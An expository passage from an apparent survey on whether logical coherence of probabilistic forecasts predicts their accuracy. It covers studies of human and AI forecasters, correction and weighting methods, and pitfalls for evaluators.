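For an event and its opposite, the two sides are equal, by the disagreement identity from the section on different AI systems. If the two forecasts are $a$ and $c$, the visible error is $(a+c-1)^2/2$. The table shows both parts when the true probability is 50%:

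| Forecasts for the event and its opposite | Visible error | Hidden error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| 90% and 20% | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| 55% and 55% | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

A less coherent forecaster can be much more accurate. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are coherent, but their squared error is 64 times that of the incoherent forecasts 55% and 55%. Equally incoherent forecasts can also differ greatly in accuracy. The last two rows have the same visible error, but one has fifty times the total error of the other.

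Chen and Li could measure hidden errors because their problems have exact answers. They asked four systems for the probability of the same event in two formats and compared absolute errors. The average error of the two answers equals half the gap between them, which is visible without knowing the correct answer, plus the hidden distance from the correct answer to the range between them. In one case, the commercial model Jev answered 84% in one format and 97% in the other, while the correct answer was 69.4%. The average error was 21.1 percentage points, of which only 6.5 was visible from the gap.

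Across the four systems, the visible part was between 11% and 52% of the average error. The open-weight model Kev had the lowest share and Jev the highest. Kev's two answers differed by 6 points on average and were off by 29, while Jev's differed by 19 points and were off by 19. Jev was clearly more accurate on these questions, even though its answers were three times as inconsistent.

### Coherent forecasters that know nothing

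As the first section mentioned, a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass consistency checks by answering 50% to every question or by being certain of one arbitrary outcome. Both strategies are fully coherent on a single event and its opposite, but only the second remains coherent when the questions have more than two possible outcomes. The table compares three imaginary forecasters on the 14 combinations of four stock-return ranges that Andrews and Sarkar asked about.

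| Forecaster | Arbitrage profit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each range 25% and adds up the rest | 0 | 0.214 |
| Answers 50% to all 14 questions | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Is certain that the return falls in one range | 0 | 0 if right, 0.571 if wrong |

The forecaster that always answers 50% passes all seven negation checks, but its answers for the four single ranges add up to 200%. The dogmatic forecaster's answers match one of the corners exactly, so they stay coherent however many unconditional questions the evaluator adds. But if the return falls in a range other than the one it predicted, it gets eight of the 14 questions completely wrong.

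Real models can show this kind of coherence. Dragonevskiy measured how far several small models' answers were from 50%, on a scale where 0 means an even chance and 1 means complete certainty. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent on the main checks within one question format, but it also scored close to 1 on nearly every type of question. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of its coherence reflects overconfidence. SmolLM3-3B gave much less certain answers about invented people and places than about real ones. Measuring confidence can therefore help interpret a low incoherence score, although a model that can answer correctly should also give confident answers.

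### Why more linked questions expose more errors

A coherent forecaster's probability for an event determines their probability for its opposite, because the two must sum to 1. Checking the sum reveals errors that change it, but not errors that raise one forecast and lower the other by the same amount.

With four outcomes and 14 events, a coherent forecaster's probabilities for three outcomes determine the fourth, and therefore all 14 answers. That leaves 11 independent ways for the answers to contradict one another. If the errors in the 14 answers were unrelated and similar in size, about 11/14, or 79%, of the total squared error would be visible as incoherence, compared with half for an event and its opposite.

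Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each with a true probability of 25%. A forecaster gives 35% to each single outcome, 50% to each pair and 65% to each group of three. The forecasts for every event and its opposite add up to 100%, so all the negation checks pass. The evaluator sees the error only when comparing the forecasts for the four single outcomes, which add up to 140%. The arbitrage profit on the full set is 0.10.

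Suppose another forecaster gives the four outcomes 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% and calculates every other probability correctly from those numbers. The total squared error from the true probabilities is 1.08, compared with 0.08 for the previous forecaster, but the arbitrage profit is zero. Asking more questions about combinations of these four outcomes would never reveal the mistake.

Additional questions therefore help most when errors differ from question to question. They can't reveal a mistaken belief that the forecaster applies consistently. For example, a model that overestimates the chance of a recession may also overestimate unemployment and bankruptcies to match, and its forecasts could still be coherent.

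### Is it better to be closer to coherence?

No person or model is likely to be fully coherent on a large set of questions, so it matters whether partial improvement helps. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that incoherent forecasts can always be moved towards coherence in a way that is certain to improve their accuracy and also reduces how much a bettor can win from them. Konek, who summarizes this argument in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks it needs a small adjustment.

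For squared errors, a straight line to the nearest coherent point has both benefits. Moving a fraction $\lambda$ of the way there lowers the total squared error by at least

$$(2\lambda-\lambda^2)\,\|p-q\|^2.$$

Going halfway therefore secures at least three quarters of the guaranteed gain. For instance, moving from 60% and 60% to 55% and 55% lowers the total from 0.520 to 0.505 and the arbitrage profit from 0.10 to 0.05. In general, going halfway cuts that profit by at least half.

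The main objection is that this compares a forecaster only with an improved version of itself. It doesn't follow that a forecaster with a low incoherence score is better than one with a high score, as forecasts of 90% and 10% show. One could reply that the squared distance still measures something for any forecaster, namely the guaranteed gain in accuracy that it missed. Someone who misses a guaranteed 90 dollars seems to make a worse mistake than someone who misses 1 dollar, but may still be much richer. For a user who wants accurate forecasts, total error matters more than the part that arithmetic could have removed.

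Another objection is that luck can determine which of two forecasters is more coherent. Suppose that X gives an event 90% and its opposite 20%, while Y gives them 55% and 60%. X is more coherent, because its total exceeds 100% by 10 points and Y's by 15. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely under one answer as under the other, and apply Bayes' rule separately to each question:

| | X's excess over 100% | Y's excess over 100% |
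|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 10 points | 15 points |
| After evidence for the event | 3 points | 10 points |
| After evidence against the event | 19 points | 9 points |

X remains the more coherent forecaster if the evidence favours the event, but not if it goes against it. Neither forecaster reasons differently in the two cases, so the change in rank doesn't reflect how well they reason.

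The example depends on how incoherent forecasters learn. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard Bayesian rule isn't defined for someone whose starting probabilities are incoherent. They extend an argument based on bets made before and after learning to derive a requirement that any such forecaster's updating plan should meet. A better rule than the one in the example might therefore weaken the objection. Still, if an evaluator ranks two models by their incoherence on a single day, the next piece of news could reverse the order.

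### What a score proves

The following conclusions hold mathematically if the questions have the logical links the evaluator assumes and the measure equals zero only for coherent forecasts.

| | Nonzero score | Zero score |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves about the forecasts | No single probability distribution could have produced them | At least one probability distribution could have produced them |
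| What it proves about accuracy | Some coherent set would score better in every outcome | No other set would score at least as well in every outcome |
| What it leaves open | Which forecast is wrong, and how large the hidden error is | Whether any of the forecasts is close to the truth |

A nonzero score also puts a lower bound on the largest error. If the arbitrage profit is 0.10, at least one forecast differs from its true probability by 10 percentage points or more. A score of zero doesn't limit how large the errors can be, and the next linked question could still reveal a contradiction.

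## Do more coherent forecasters turn out to be more accurate?

More coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, among people and AI systems alike. Part of the reason is that capable forecasters are usually better at both coherence and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that removing contradictions improves forecasts. In experiments that tested this, corrections that used only the probabilities had mixed and mostly small effects, while corrections that also used the reasoning behind the forecasts helped more.

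### Fifteen forecasters from 2024

The dominance theorem guarantees that an incoherent forecaster could have scored better, but not that more coherent forecasters actually score better. To test whether they do, Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known outcomes that were too recent to be in the models' training data. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and August 2024. They also used 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. The answer to such questions is usually "yes", so the model changed names and other key details in some of the questions to get more "no" answers.

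GPT-4o then wrote the logically related questions. A negation or paraphrase needs only one original question, but a conjunction needs two that someone might sensibly combine. A model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and Paleka and colleagues kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. Another model rejected sets without the intended logical link, such as a negation that wasn't the opposite of the original question.

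The 15 forecasters used eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Some had to reason before answering and others gave a probability immediately. Paleka and colleagues excluded any forecaster with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including such weak forecasters would have unfairly strengthened the case for a correlation.

This table shows how closely incoherence on the logarithmic measure correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

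| Check | Metaculus and Manifold questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditions | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the frequentist measure, the correlations for all ten checks together were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

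The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 40 (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures), so it probably overstates the relationship. But both conditional checks had correlations above 0.65 in all four comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck. Their correlations may be high because a forecaster can't pass these checks by answering 50% to everything.

With so few forecasters, most of the other figures are very uncertain. Even if we treat all 14 forecasters as independent, the 95% interval for the overall correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0.13 to 0.87. The interval for the negative correlation on negation runs from −0.75 to 0.21, so that result could easily be due to chance.

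### How much of this is general ability?

A model with more knowledge and better reasoning should make fewer logical mistakes and forecast better. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the correlation they found between consistency and accuracy. They also measured how well the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, predicted their Brier scores. The correlation was 0.55 for the Metaculus and Manifold questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better on both sets of questions.

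Suppose that coherence and accuracy were related only through whatever MMLU measures. Their correlation would then be the product of two others:

$$r_{\text{coherence, accuracy}}=r_{\text{coherence, MMLU}}\times r_{\text{MMLU, accuracy}}.$$

No correlation can exceed 1, so the product could be at most 0.55 for the first set of questions and 0.38 for the second. The observed correlations were higher, at 0.62 to 0.85 for the first set and 0.49 to 0.66 for the second. If these figures are taken at face value, MMLU scores can't explain all of the relationship.

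However, MMLU is a poor measure of the abilities that matter for forecasting, and the samples are too small to show that consistency was the better predictor. If some broader ability had a correlation of 0.9 with both coherence and accuracy, it would produce a correlation of 0.81 between them, even if neither affected the other. General ability could therefore explain most of the relationship. The same could be true of the rank correlation of 0.91 that Andrews and Sarkar found, since their 15 models also varied widely in quality.

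Comparing answers within one model avoids confusing the effect of coherence with differences in general ability between models. Potash made this comparison and still found that less coherent answers were less accurate, although difficult problems can cause both incoherence and inaccuracy.

### Nine recent agents

A fairer test would compare systems of similar ability, and FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* comes closest to that. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, tested nine agents based on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,430 yes-or-no questions from 2026. The outcomes were already known, but the agents could search only a frozen copy of the web.

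FutureSearch measured something broader than logical coherence. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but they imply an absurd 88% chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any such country.

In FutureSearch's *Does each forecaster hold one world model?*, a reviewing model grouped related questions into themes, compared each agent's forecasts with a single view of each theme, and revised those that didn't fit. It worked in date order so that later forecasts couldn't affect how it revised earlier ones. Each agent's score was the average number of percentage points by which the reviewer moved its forecasts.

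Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The most accurate agent, based on Claude Opus 5, also needed the least revision, at 0.96 points per question, while the least accurate, based on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the most, at 2.04 points.

Much of that correlation comes from these two agents. The formula for a rank correlation without ties is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

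where $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the difference between an agent's two ranks. For nine agents and a correlation of 0.85, the squared differences add up to 18. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 contribute nothing to this total because they come first and last on both lists. Applying the formula to the other seven therefore gives a correlation of 0.68. Chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in nine. Some of the seven also use the same underlying model, so they aren't independent.

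Differences between agents were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs on the consistency measure, compared with 22 on the Brier score. FutureSearch presents this as an advantage. It does show that the measure is precise, but a precise measure can be unrelated to accuracy. For example, the average length of the agents' answers might differ significantly in all 36 pairs, even if length is unrelated to accuracy.

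### Consistency or a second opinion?

A more serious problem is that the reviewer uses its own knowledge. Recognizing that an invasion of Austria is unlikely takes common sense about Europe as well as arithmetic. If the reviewer forecasts well and moves each probability towards its own view, the size of the change is partly an estimate of the agent's error. An agent could then get a poor consistency score because it disagreed with a better forecaster. Agents based on models similar to the reviewer might also need less revision because their forecasts are already closer to its own.

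A control experiment could separate these explanations. The reviewer would see each of the same forecasts alone, without the related questions. If it adjusted them just as much, and the size of the adjustments predicted accuracy just as well, consistency between forecasts would not explain the link with accuracy.

The result for Opus 5 also needs some caution because the model's training data runs to May 2026, later than that of the other agents, and the questions date from late April and May. FutureSearch checked whether the model had seen the outcomes and found no sign of it, but notes that more recent knowledge may still have helped. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result, since its product documentation promotes the same review as a way to predict accuracy.

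### Do simple checks still separate the best systems?

In 2024, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs that Paleka and colleagues tested. FutureSearch says that the best agents now rarely fail logical checks outright. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) similarly found that most models did very well on two such checks. One tested whether a model avoided rating bitcoin more likely to end 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000. The other covered outcomes that can't both happen. We can't use a check that nearly all systems pass to determine which of them is more accurate.

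But the forecasts in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* concerned different outcomes of the same event, which are easy to reconcile if a model gives them together. Forecasts for separate questions are harder to reconcile. The large negation errors that Yuan and colleagues found in GPT-5.1 with web search were worst on questions from prediction markets, where the probabilities in a typical pair summed to 28 percentage points above or below 100%, compared with 13 points on questions based on datasets. Simple checks can therefore still expose large contradictions in capable systems. Researchers have largely not tested whether the size of those contradictions also predicts which of the best systems are more accurate.

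### Weighting people by their coherence

The earliest studies of people found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) argues that these studies were too small and used mismatched measures, so that opposite errors cancelled out in the coherence score but added up in the accuracy score. Later studies did find correlations, and superforecasters made more coherent forecasts than other participants in a large forecasting tournament.

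A practical use of this link is to give more coherent people more weight when averaging a group's forecasts. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* introduced an early version of this method in 2008, and it improved group forecasts about sports and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied weights to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election and also improved accuracy. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reported two further studies, with improvements of up to 30% over a simple average.

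One common formula gives each person the weight

$$\omega=e^{-\beta\iota},$$

where $\iota$ is the distance from the person's answers to the nearest coherent set and $\beta$ sets how heavily the formula penalizes incoherence. Suppose two people estimate the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The first answers 90%, 5% and 95%, which is coherent. The second answers 50%, 30% and 60%, although the first two add up to 80%. The nearest coherent answers to these are about 43%, 23% and 67%, at a distance of 0.115. With $\beta=10$, the second person gets a weight of 0.32, compared with 1 for the first. After this correction, the weighted average for Armstrong is 79%, compared with 67% if both count equally.

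Collins and colleagues compared several ways of weighting people's answers to questions like these, using data from 58 students on 60 topics. The best method reduced the average error by 21.4%. They made each student's answers coherent before averaging, so this improvement came from identifying the students who knew more, not from removing incoherence.

Weighting students by coherence worked better when related questions were far apart than when they came one after another. A student who knows the answer is Armstrong will answer coherently even after forgetting their earlier answers. When related questions are next to each other, a student who doesn't know can also be coherent by making the probabilities add up. A language model that answers each question in a separate session is much like a student whose related questions are far apart, so its coherence should be better evidence of what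 it knows than coherence within a single conversation.

Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people calculated probabilities about two species of turtle from given statistics. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%. But the right answers followed from Bayes' theorem, so anyone who reasoned coherently from the statistics was also accurate.

Neither task closely resembles forecasting. The answers to the general-knowledge questions were either true or false, and heavy weighting favoured people who were certain. That helps when some people know the answer, but nobody knows the outcome of most future events. Weighting can also favour uninformative answers. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which happened to be coherent. In one version of the task with very heavy weighting, groups of 100 were slightly less accurate than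 groups of 25 because they were more likely to include one of these four.

Coherence on one set of questions also predicted accuracy less well on other questions than on the same ones. In the general-knowledge task, weighting students by their coherence on other topics helped only a little, and hardly at all when related questions came one after another. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* likewise found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. If AI systems behave the same way, an evaluator who wants to know how well a model forecasts epidemics should not rely on its consistency in forecasting elections.

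### Removing contradictions from forecasts

Weighting uses coherence to find good forecasters, whereas correction tries to improve a given forecaster's forecasts. Correction seems to work for people. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* reports that removing each person's contradictions improved that person's forecasts, and *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that such corrections always helped. However, moving a whole set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set is mathematically certain to improve its Brier score, so these results are less impressive than they sound.

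That guarantee doesn't apply to individual questions, but a system usually has to correct the one forecast that a user asked for. ArbitrageForecaster, the program by Paleka and colleagues that did not reliably improve accuracy, corrects one forecast at a time. It takes a question, writes one or more related questions, gets the underlying model's forecast for each, and calculates the coherent forecasts that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the model's. It then returns the new forecast for the original question.

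One round of this doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70% for three successive rewordings of a question. The system corrects the first using the second and the second using the third, so the first two become about 55% and 65% and still differ. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the process up to four times. They tested only a few checks, because applying all ten would have taken 49 model calls per question for one round and nearly six million for four, and the four rounds would have cost about 2,500 dollars per question.

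These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds. The incoherence scores are on the logarithmic measure.

| Check used for correction | Incoherence on that check | Incoherence on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
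| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation nearly eliminated negation errors, but it made the forecasts less accurate and more than doubled their incoherence on the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131. A developer who looked only at the negation check would have seen only the large improvement.

The other two checks improved the Brier score by 5% to 7%, but the improvement may have little to do with coherence. Correcting for paraphrase amounts to averaging the model's answers to several wordings, and averaging estimates often improves accuracy by itself.

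In this experiment, incoherence across all ten checks was a better guide to accuracy than incoherence on the corrected check alone. Overall coherence and accuracy both improved in two systems and both worsened in the other two. With only one model and four systems, this could be a coincidence.

### What FutureSearch's revisions achieved

FutureSearch compared each agent's accuracy before and after its review. All nine agents' Brier scores improved, but only four of the improvements were statistically significant. Sonnet 5 improved the most, by 0.0031, and Opus 5 the least, by 0.0003. These gains are small, but they matter when the ranking is close, and only about 0.003 separated the second-best agent from the fourth.

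Agents whose forecasts needed more revision also gained more accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. FutureSearch takes this as evidence that inconsistent agents have more room to improve. But some correlation is expected, since a review that changes almost nothing can't improve accuracy much. The reviewer may also simply have been a good forecaster, and so helped most where an agent disagreed with it and was wrong. The results show that a review can improve forecasts, but they don't establish that the improvement comes from greater consistency.

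### Accuracy without coherence, and coherence without accuracy

Yuan and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They started with forecasts that GPT-5.1 made, using web search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an opposite question and, where possible, a list of alternative outcomes and a series of nested events. A manual check of 150 of these question sets found no errors in the logical links between questions.

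They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, to revise the forecasts. The model received all the related questions together, along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning. The training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy on past questions, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts.

The revisions improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%) and removed most of the contradictions. Yuan and colleagues compared these revisions with several alternatives. In the table, "violations" are probabilities that don't add up to 100%, and negative numbers are improvements over the original forecasts.

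| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model without the consistency term | −9.7% | −52% |
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model that reads ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% |
| Projection onto the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
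| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with the rules but not the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation came sixth and last for accuracy. Untrained GPT-5.1 made the forecasts perfectly coherent but less accurate when it was given them along with the probability rules. When it was given the reasoning behind the forecasts, it made them more accurate but left most of the violations. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether the 4% loss could be due to chance, but they found that their own method was significantly more accurate than the untrained model with the rules.

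Projection helped so little partly because the forecasts for the added questions were worse. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. The disagreement identity implies that averaging the two forecasts for each event would have given a score of about 0.152, no better than the original forecasts. Nearly all of the guaranteed gain would have been on the opposite questions rather than the original ones. A similar weakness on opposite questions may explain why correcting for negation made GPT-4o-mini less accurate in ArbitrageForecaster.

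The consistency term and the related questions seem to have contributed little to accuracy. Leaving out either one changed the improvement in Brier score by less than half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Leaving out the reasoning eliminated about 70% of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues reasonably say that all three parts are needed to improve accuracy and consistency together, but most of the accuracy gain came from the reasoning and from training on outcomes.

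The experiment also suggests that accuracy affects coherence more than coherence affects accuracy. Training the model for accuracy without rewarding consistency still cut violations by about half. Training on outcomes had a similar effect on the small Qwen model discussed earlier. Coherent forecasts, however, can still be far from the truth. More accurate systems would therefore tend to be more coherent even if coherence didn't improve accuracy.

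Training for consistency can still be worthwhile. Accuracy training alone reduced violations by 52%, and adding consistency training brought the reduction to 86% with no significant loss of accuracy. A user could therefore combine the forecasts with far fewer contradictions.

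## When is persistent incoherence evidence of poor forecasting?

Persistent incoherence is evidence of poor forecasting only if it is more common among poor forecasters than among good ones. Every incoherent forecaster could have scored better, but an evaluator choosing between forecasters needs to know which is better. Incoherence helps show this only if something would remove contradictions from a good forecaster's predictions but leave them in a poor forecaster's.

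### How much should a lasting contradiction count?

Let $I$ stand for persistent incoherence. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{poor}\mid I)}{P(\text{good}\mid I)}=\frac{P(\text{poor})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(I\mid\text{poor})}{P(I\mid\text{good})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the contradictions are not evidence about the forecaster's quality. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the even starting odds that a forecaster is poor.

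| Correction | Poor forecasters with lasting contradictions | Good forecasters with lasting contradictions | Chance that an incoherent forecaster is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Cheap, and good forecasters get it | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Automatic for everyone | 5% | 5% | 50% |

Persistent contradictions are evidence of poor forecasting only when good forecasters lose their contradictions and poor ones keep them. If nothing corrects contradictions, nearly everyone has them, so finding one barely changes the odds that a forecaster is poor. If a program removes them from everyone's forecasts, the few that remain are equally uninformative. The probability that a forecaster with a persistent contradiction is poor also depends on how common poor forecasters are. If only a fifth of forecasters are poor, it falls from 86% to 60%.

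A coherent score in the first row would lower the chance that a forecaster is poor to 33%. But only 7.5% of forecasters would have such a score, and it would no longer help distinguish poor forecasters from the others if another 5% of the poor forecasters became coherent by giving uninformative answers.

Additional checks provide less evidence than they seem to, because a model that fails one check often fails others for the same reason. Ten checks with the first row's ratio would raise a 50% probability to 63% only if they were independent. Finding the same contradiction a month later also adds almost no evidence if the model's weights are fixed, because the model had no chance to correct it. A price gap that lasts a month is different because traders had chances to close it throughout that time.

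The ratio also differs between checks. Any developer could easily test for negation errors, yet capable systems still make large ones, so negation may be closer to the first row than its simplicity suggests. Larger negation errors might even accompany better forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, negation errors grew when a model learned from outcomes, so an evaluator who checked only negation would have preferred the model before that training. Consistency on conditional questions had the strongest link with accuracy in the 2024 study by Paleka and colleagues, which suggests a ratio further from 1.

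### Do the questions really contradict each other?

Badly paired questions can make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. Suppose an evaluator treats "Will parliament pass the bill by June?" and "Will parliament reject the bill by June?" as opposites. Parliament may still be debating the bill in June, so 40% and 30% are coherent answers, but the evaluator would record an arbitrage profit of 0.15. If one pair in twenty had a flaw this large, a coherent forecaster would show an average profit of 0.0075, more than three times the figure Andrews and Sarkar measured for GPT-OSS-120B.

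Such pairs also penalize careful readers. A forecaster who overlooks the third possibility and answers 40% and 60% passes the check.

To find these flaws, an evaluator can ask a person or another model to describe an outcome in which both events happen or neither does. If many dissimilar forecasters give one pair probabilities whose sum misses 100% by about the same amount, the evaluator should recheck that pair first. A safer approach is to write questions that are logically linked by design, as Andrews and Sarkar did by using ranges of a single stock return. When questions come from different platforms, the evaluator also has to compare the rules for settling them.

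Software that misreads answers can create contradictions too. Dragonevskiy discarded a first run because the letter for one answer option matched the beginning of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers. A filter for unusable responses missed the problem, but comparing the same claim across question formats revealed it. Potash changed the rules for extracting the final probability from longer responses, which changed 125 of Claude Haiku 5.5's recorded answers, and checked each change by hand. Evaluators should read the full responses behind the largest contradictions before attributing them to the forecaster.

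### Contradictions that a review removes

A reviewing step can remove contradictions without adding knowledge. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile forecasts without training it for the task, the model removed every coherence violation but made the forecasts less accurate. Dragonevskiy found that the effect on accuracy can depend on how the claims are related. Moving a small model's answers about facts to the nearest coherent set raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims and their negations, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

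Some systems also adjust new forecasts to fit old ones. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* describes a product that compares each forecast with the user's earlier forecasts and other users' published forecasts. An evaluator who asks two related questions from one account may get consistent answers because the system fitted the second to the first. The product does show which forecasts it considered and how they affected the result.

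An evaluator can detect this by using separate accounts with no shared history and by obtaining the forecasts made before the review. Scoring the forecasts from before and after the review on questions with known outcomes then shows whether the review improved accuracy. When FutureSearch made this comparison for its production system, the score improved by 0.0014 on a thousand past questions. The review left most forecasts unchanged because most questions had no related ones. Across nine other agents, the average gain on the forecasts it changed was 0.0048. An evaluator should report the average gain both on all questions and on changed forecasts, because the first doesn't show how well the review works when it changes a forecast.

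### Training on the test

Training a model to pass consistency checks makes its results on them weaker evidence of how well it forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warned of this in 2024, and their checks on questions about 2028 are public, so anyone can train on them. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment with a betting penalty, half of the runs produced coherent answers that no longer tracked the truth.

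The remedy is to test wordings and relations that the training did not use. Dragonevskiy replaced the phrase "it is not the case that" with "it is false that". The improvement on negation carried over, although results still depended somewhat on the wording. Another test used transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C), which training had not targeted. The combined Brier and betting penalties lowered average incoherence on this relation from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. Incoherence on conjunctions, also untargeted, barely changed in the first experiment. An evaluator who sees large gains on familiar relations and none on new ones should suspect that the model has only learned to pass the familiar checks.

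Andrews suggests having a second model write new problems based on what the first got wrong. Dragonevskiy's results suggest that a program can learn which claims to target. A small network that bet on an unlabeled mixture of linked and unlinked claims learned to put 75% of its stakes on the linked ones, up from about half.

### One forecaster, several scores

An evaluator can also mistake the effect of a prompt for a property of the model. GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit depended heavily on irrelevant remarks and on whether related questions were presented together. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about the next day's return, the forecasts were significantly more coherent if the prompt's introduction told the model to think about the next three days instead of two. They caution that their ranking of 15 models might change under other prompts.

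Assigning roles to models may have similar effects. Andrews cites a study by Wen in which giving models roles such as "biotechnology expert" made their spending choices much less consistent. That study concerned preferences, so the effect on probabilities could differ.

The result can also depend on the measure. After outcome training, the small Qwen model did 12% better on the "or" check by the logarithmic measure but 28% worse by the frequentist one.

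The software that runs a model can also affect its accuracy. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* reports that GPT-5.5's accuracy score improved by 0.009 when it ran in its developer's agent software instead of FutureSearch's. The same change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort. These results are about accuracy, but they suggest that a consistency score also reflects both the model and the software that runs it.

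An evaluator can detect all of this by running every system under the same set of prompts and checking whether the ranking holds across them. If it doesn't, the most relevant score is the one from the conditions closest to actual use, usually one question per session.

### Noise that looks like a belief

A noisy forecaster can look persistently incoherent if it is tested with only one wording. Suppose a model's gap averages zero across wordings but varies normally, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. In a single wording, the average size of its gap will be about 0.4, which is larger than for any of Potash's seven models.

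In a small test, one wrong answer can account for nearly all of the score. Potash ran ten checks on cause and effect, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's average gap of 0.030 came almost entirely from one answer. The question was how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the share among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. But those batteries came mostly from one production line. Adjusting for this gives 60.5%, the figure implied by the model's other answers.

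An evaluator can test whether a gap is stable by splitting the wordings into two groups. If a question's gap is similar in size and direction in both groups, it probably reflects something stable about how the model handles that question. If the gaps in the two groups are unrelated, they are mostly noise.

### The case for using consistency over decades

The strongest argument for consistency scores is that some forecasts can't be tested any other way. FutureSearch notes that the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, settled only about 500 questions in four years. Past questions don't help with decade-long forecasts either, because scoring one today would require a model with no knowledge of the last ten years, and the model's training data already covers them.

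Consistency checks work the same way for forecasts about 2050 as for forecasts about next month. They are also precise. Andrews and Sarkar could statistically distinguish 101 of 105 pairs of models by arbitrage profit, but only 32 by Brier score.

FutureSearch accepts that consistent forecasts can be wrong, but argues that this is hard to do when each forecast is reasonable by itself, because the errors would all have to be consistent with one another. It considers consistency the best signal available for long-range questions, but wouldn't rely on it alone. Even weak evidence is useful if the test is easy to run and the alternative is a guess. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would move even odds to 60%.

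### The case against extrapolating

The evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months. The theory of persistence gives a reason to expect a weaker link over decades, because nobody can train a model on outcomes from 2050 and few users will notice contradictions in forecasts that far ahead. Good forecasters may therefore keep their long-range contradictions as often as poor ones do, which would move the likelihood ratio towards 1. Developers could prevent these contradictions by training for consistency, which doesn't require known outcomes, but that training could also make poorly informed forecasts coherent.

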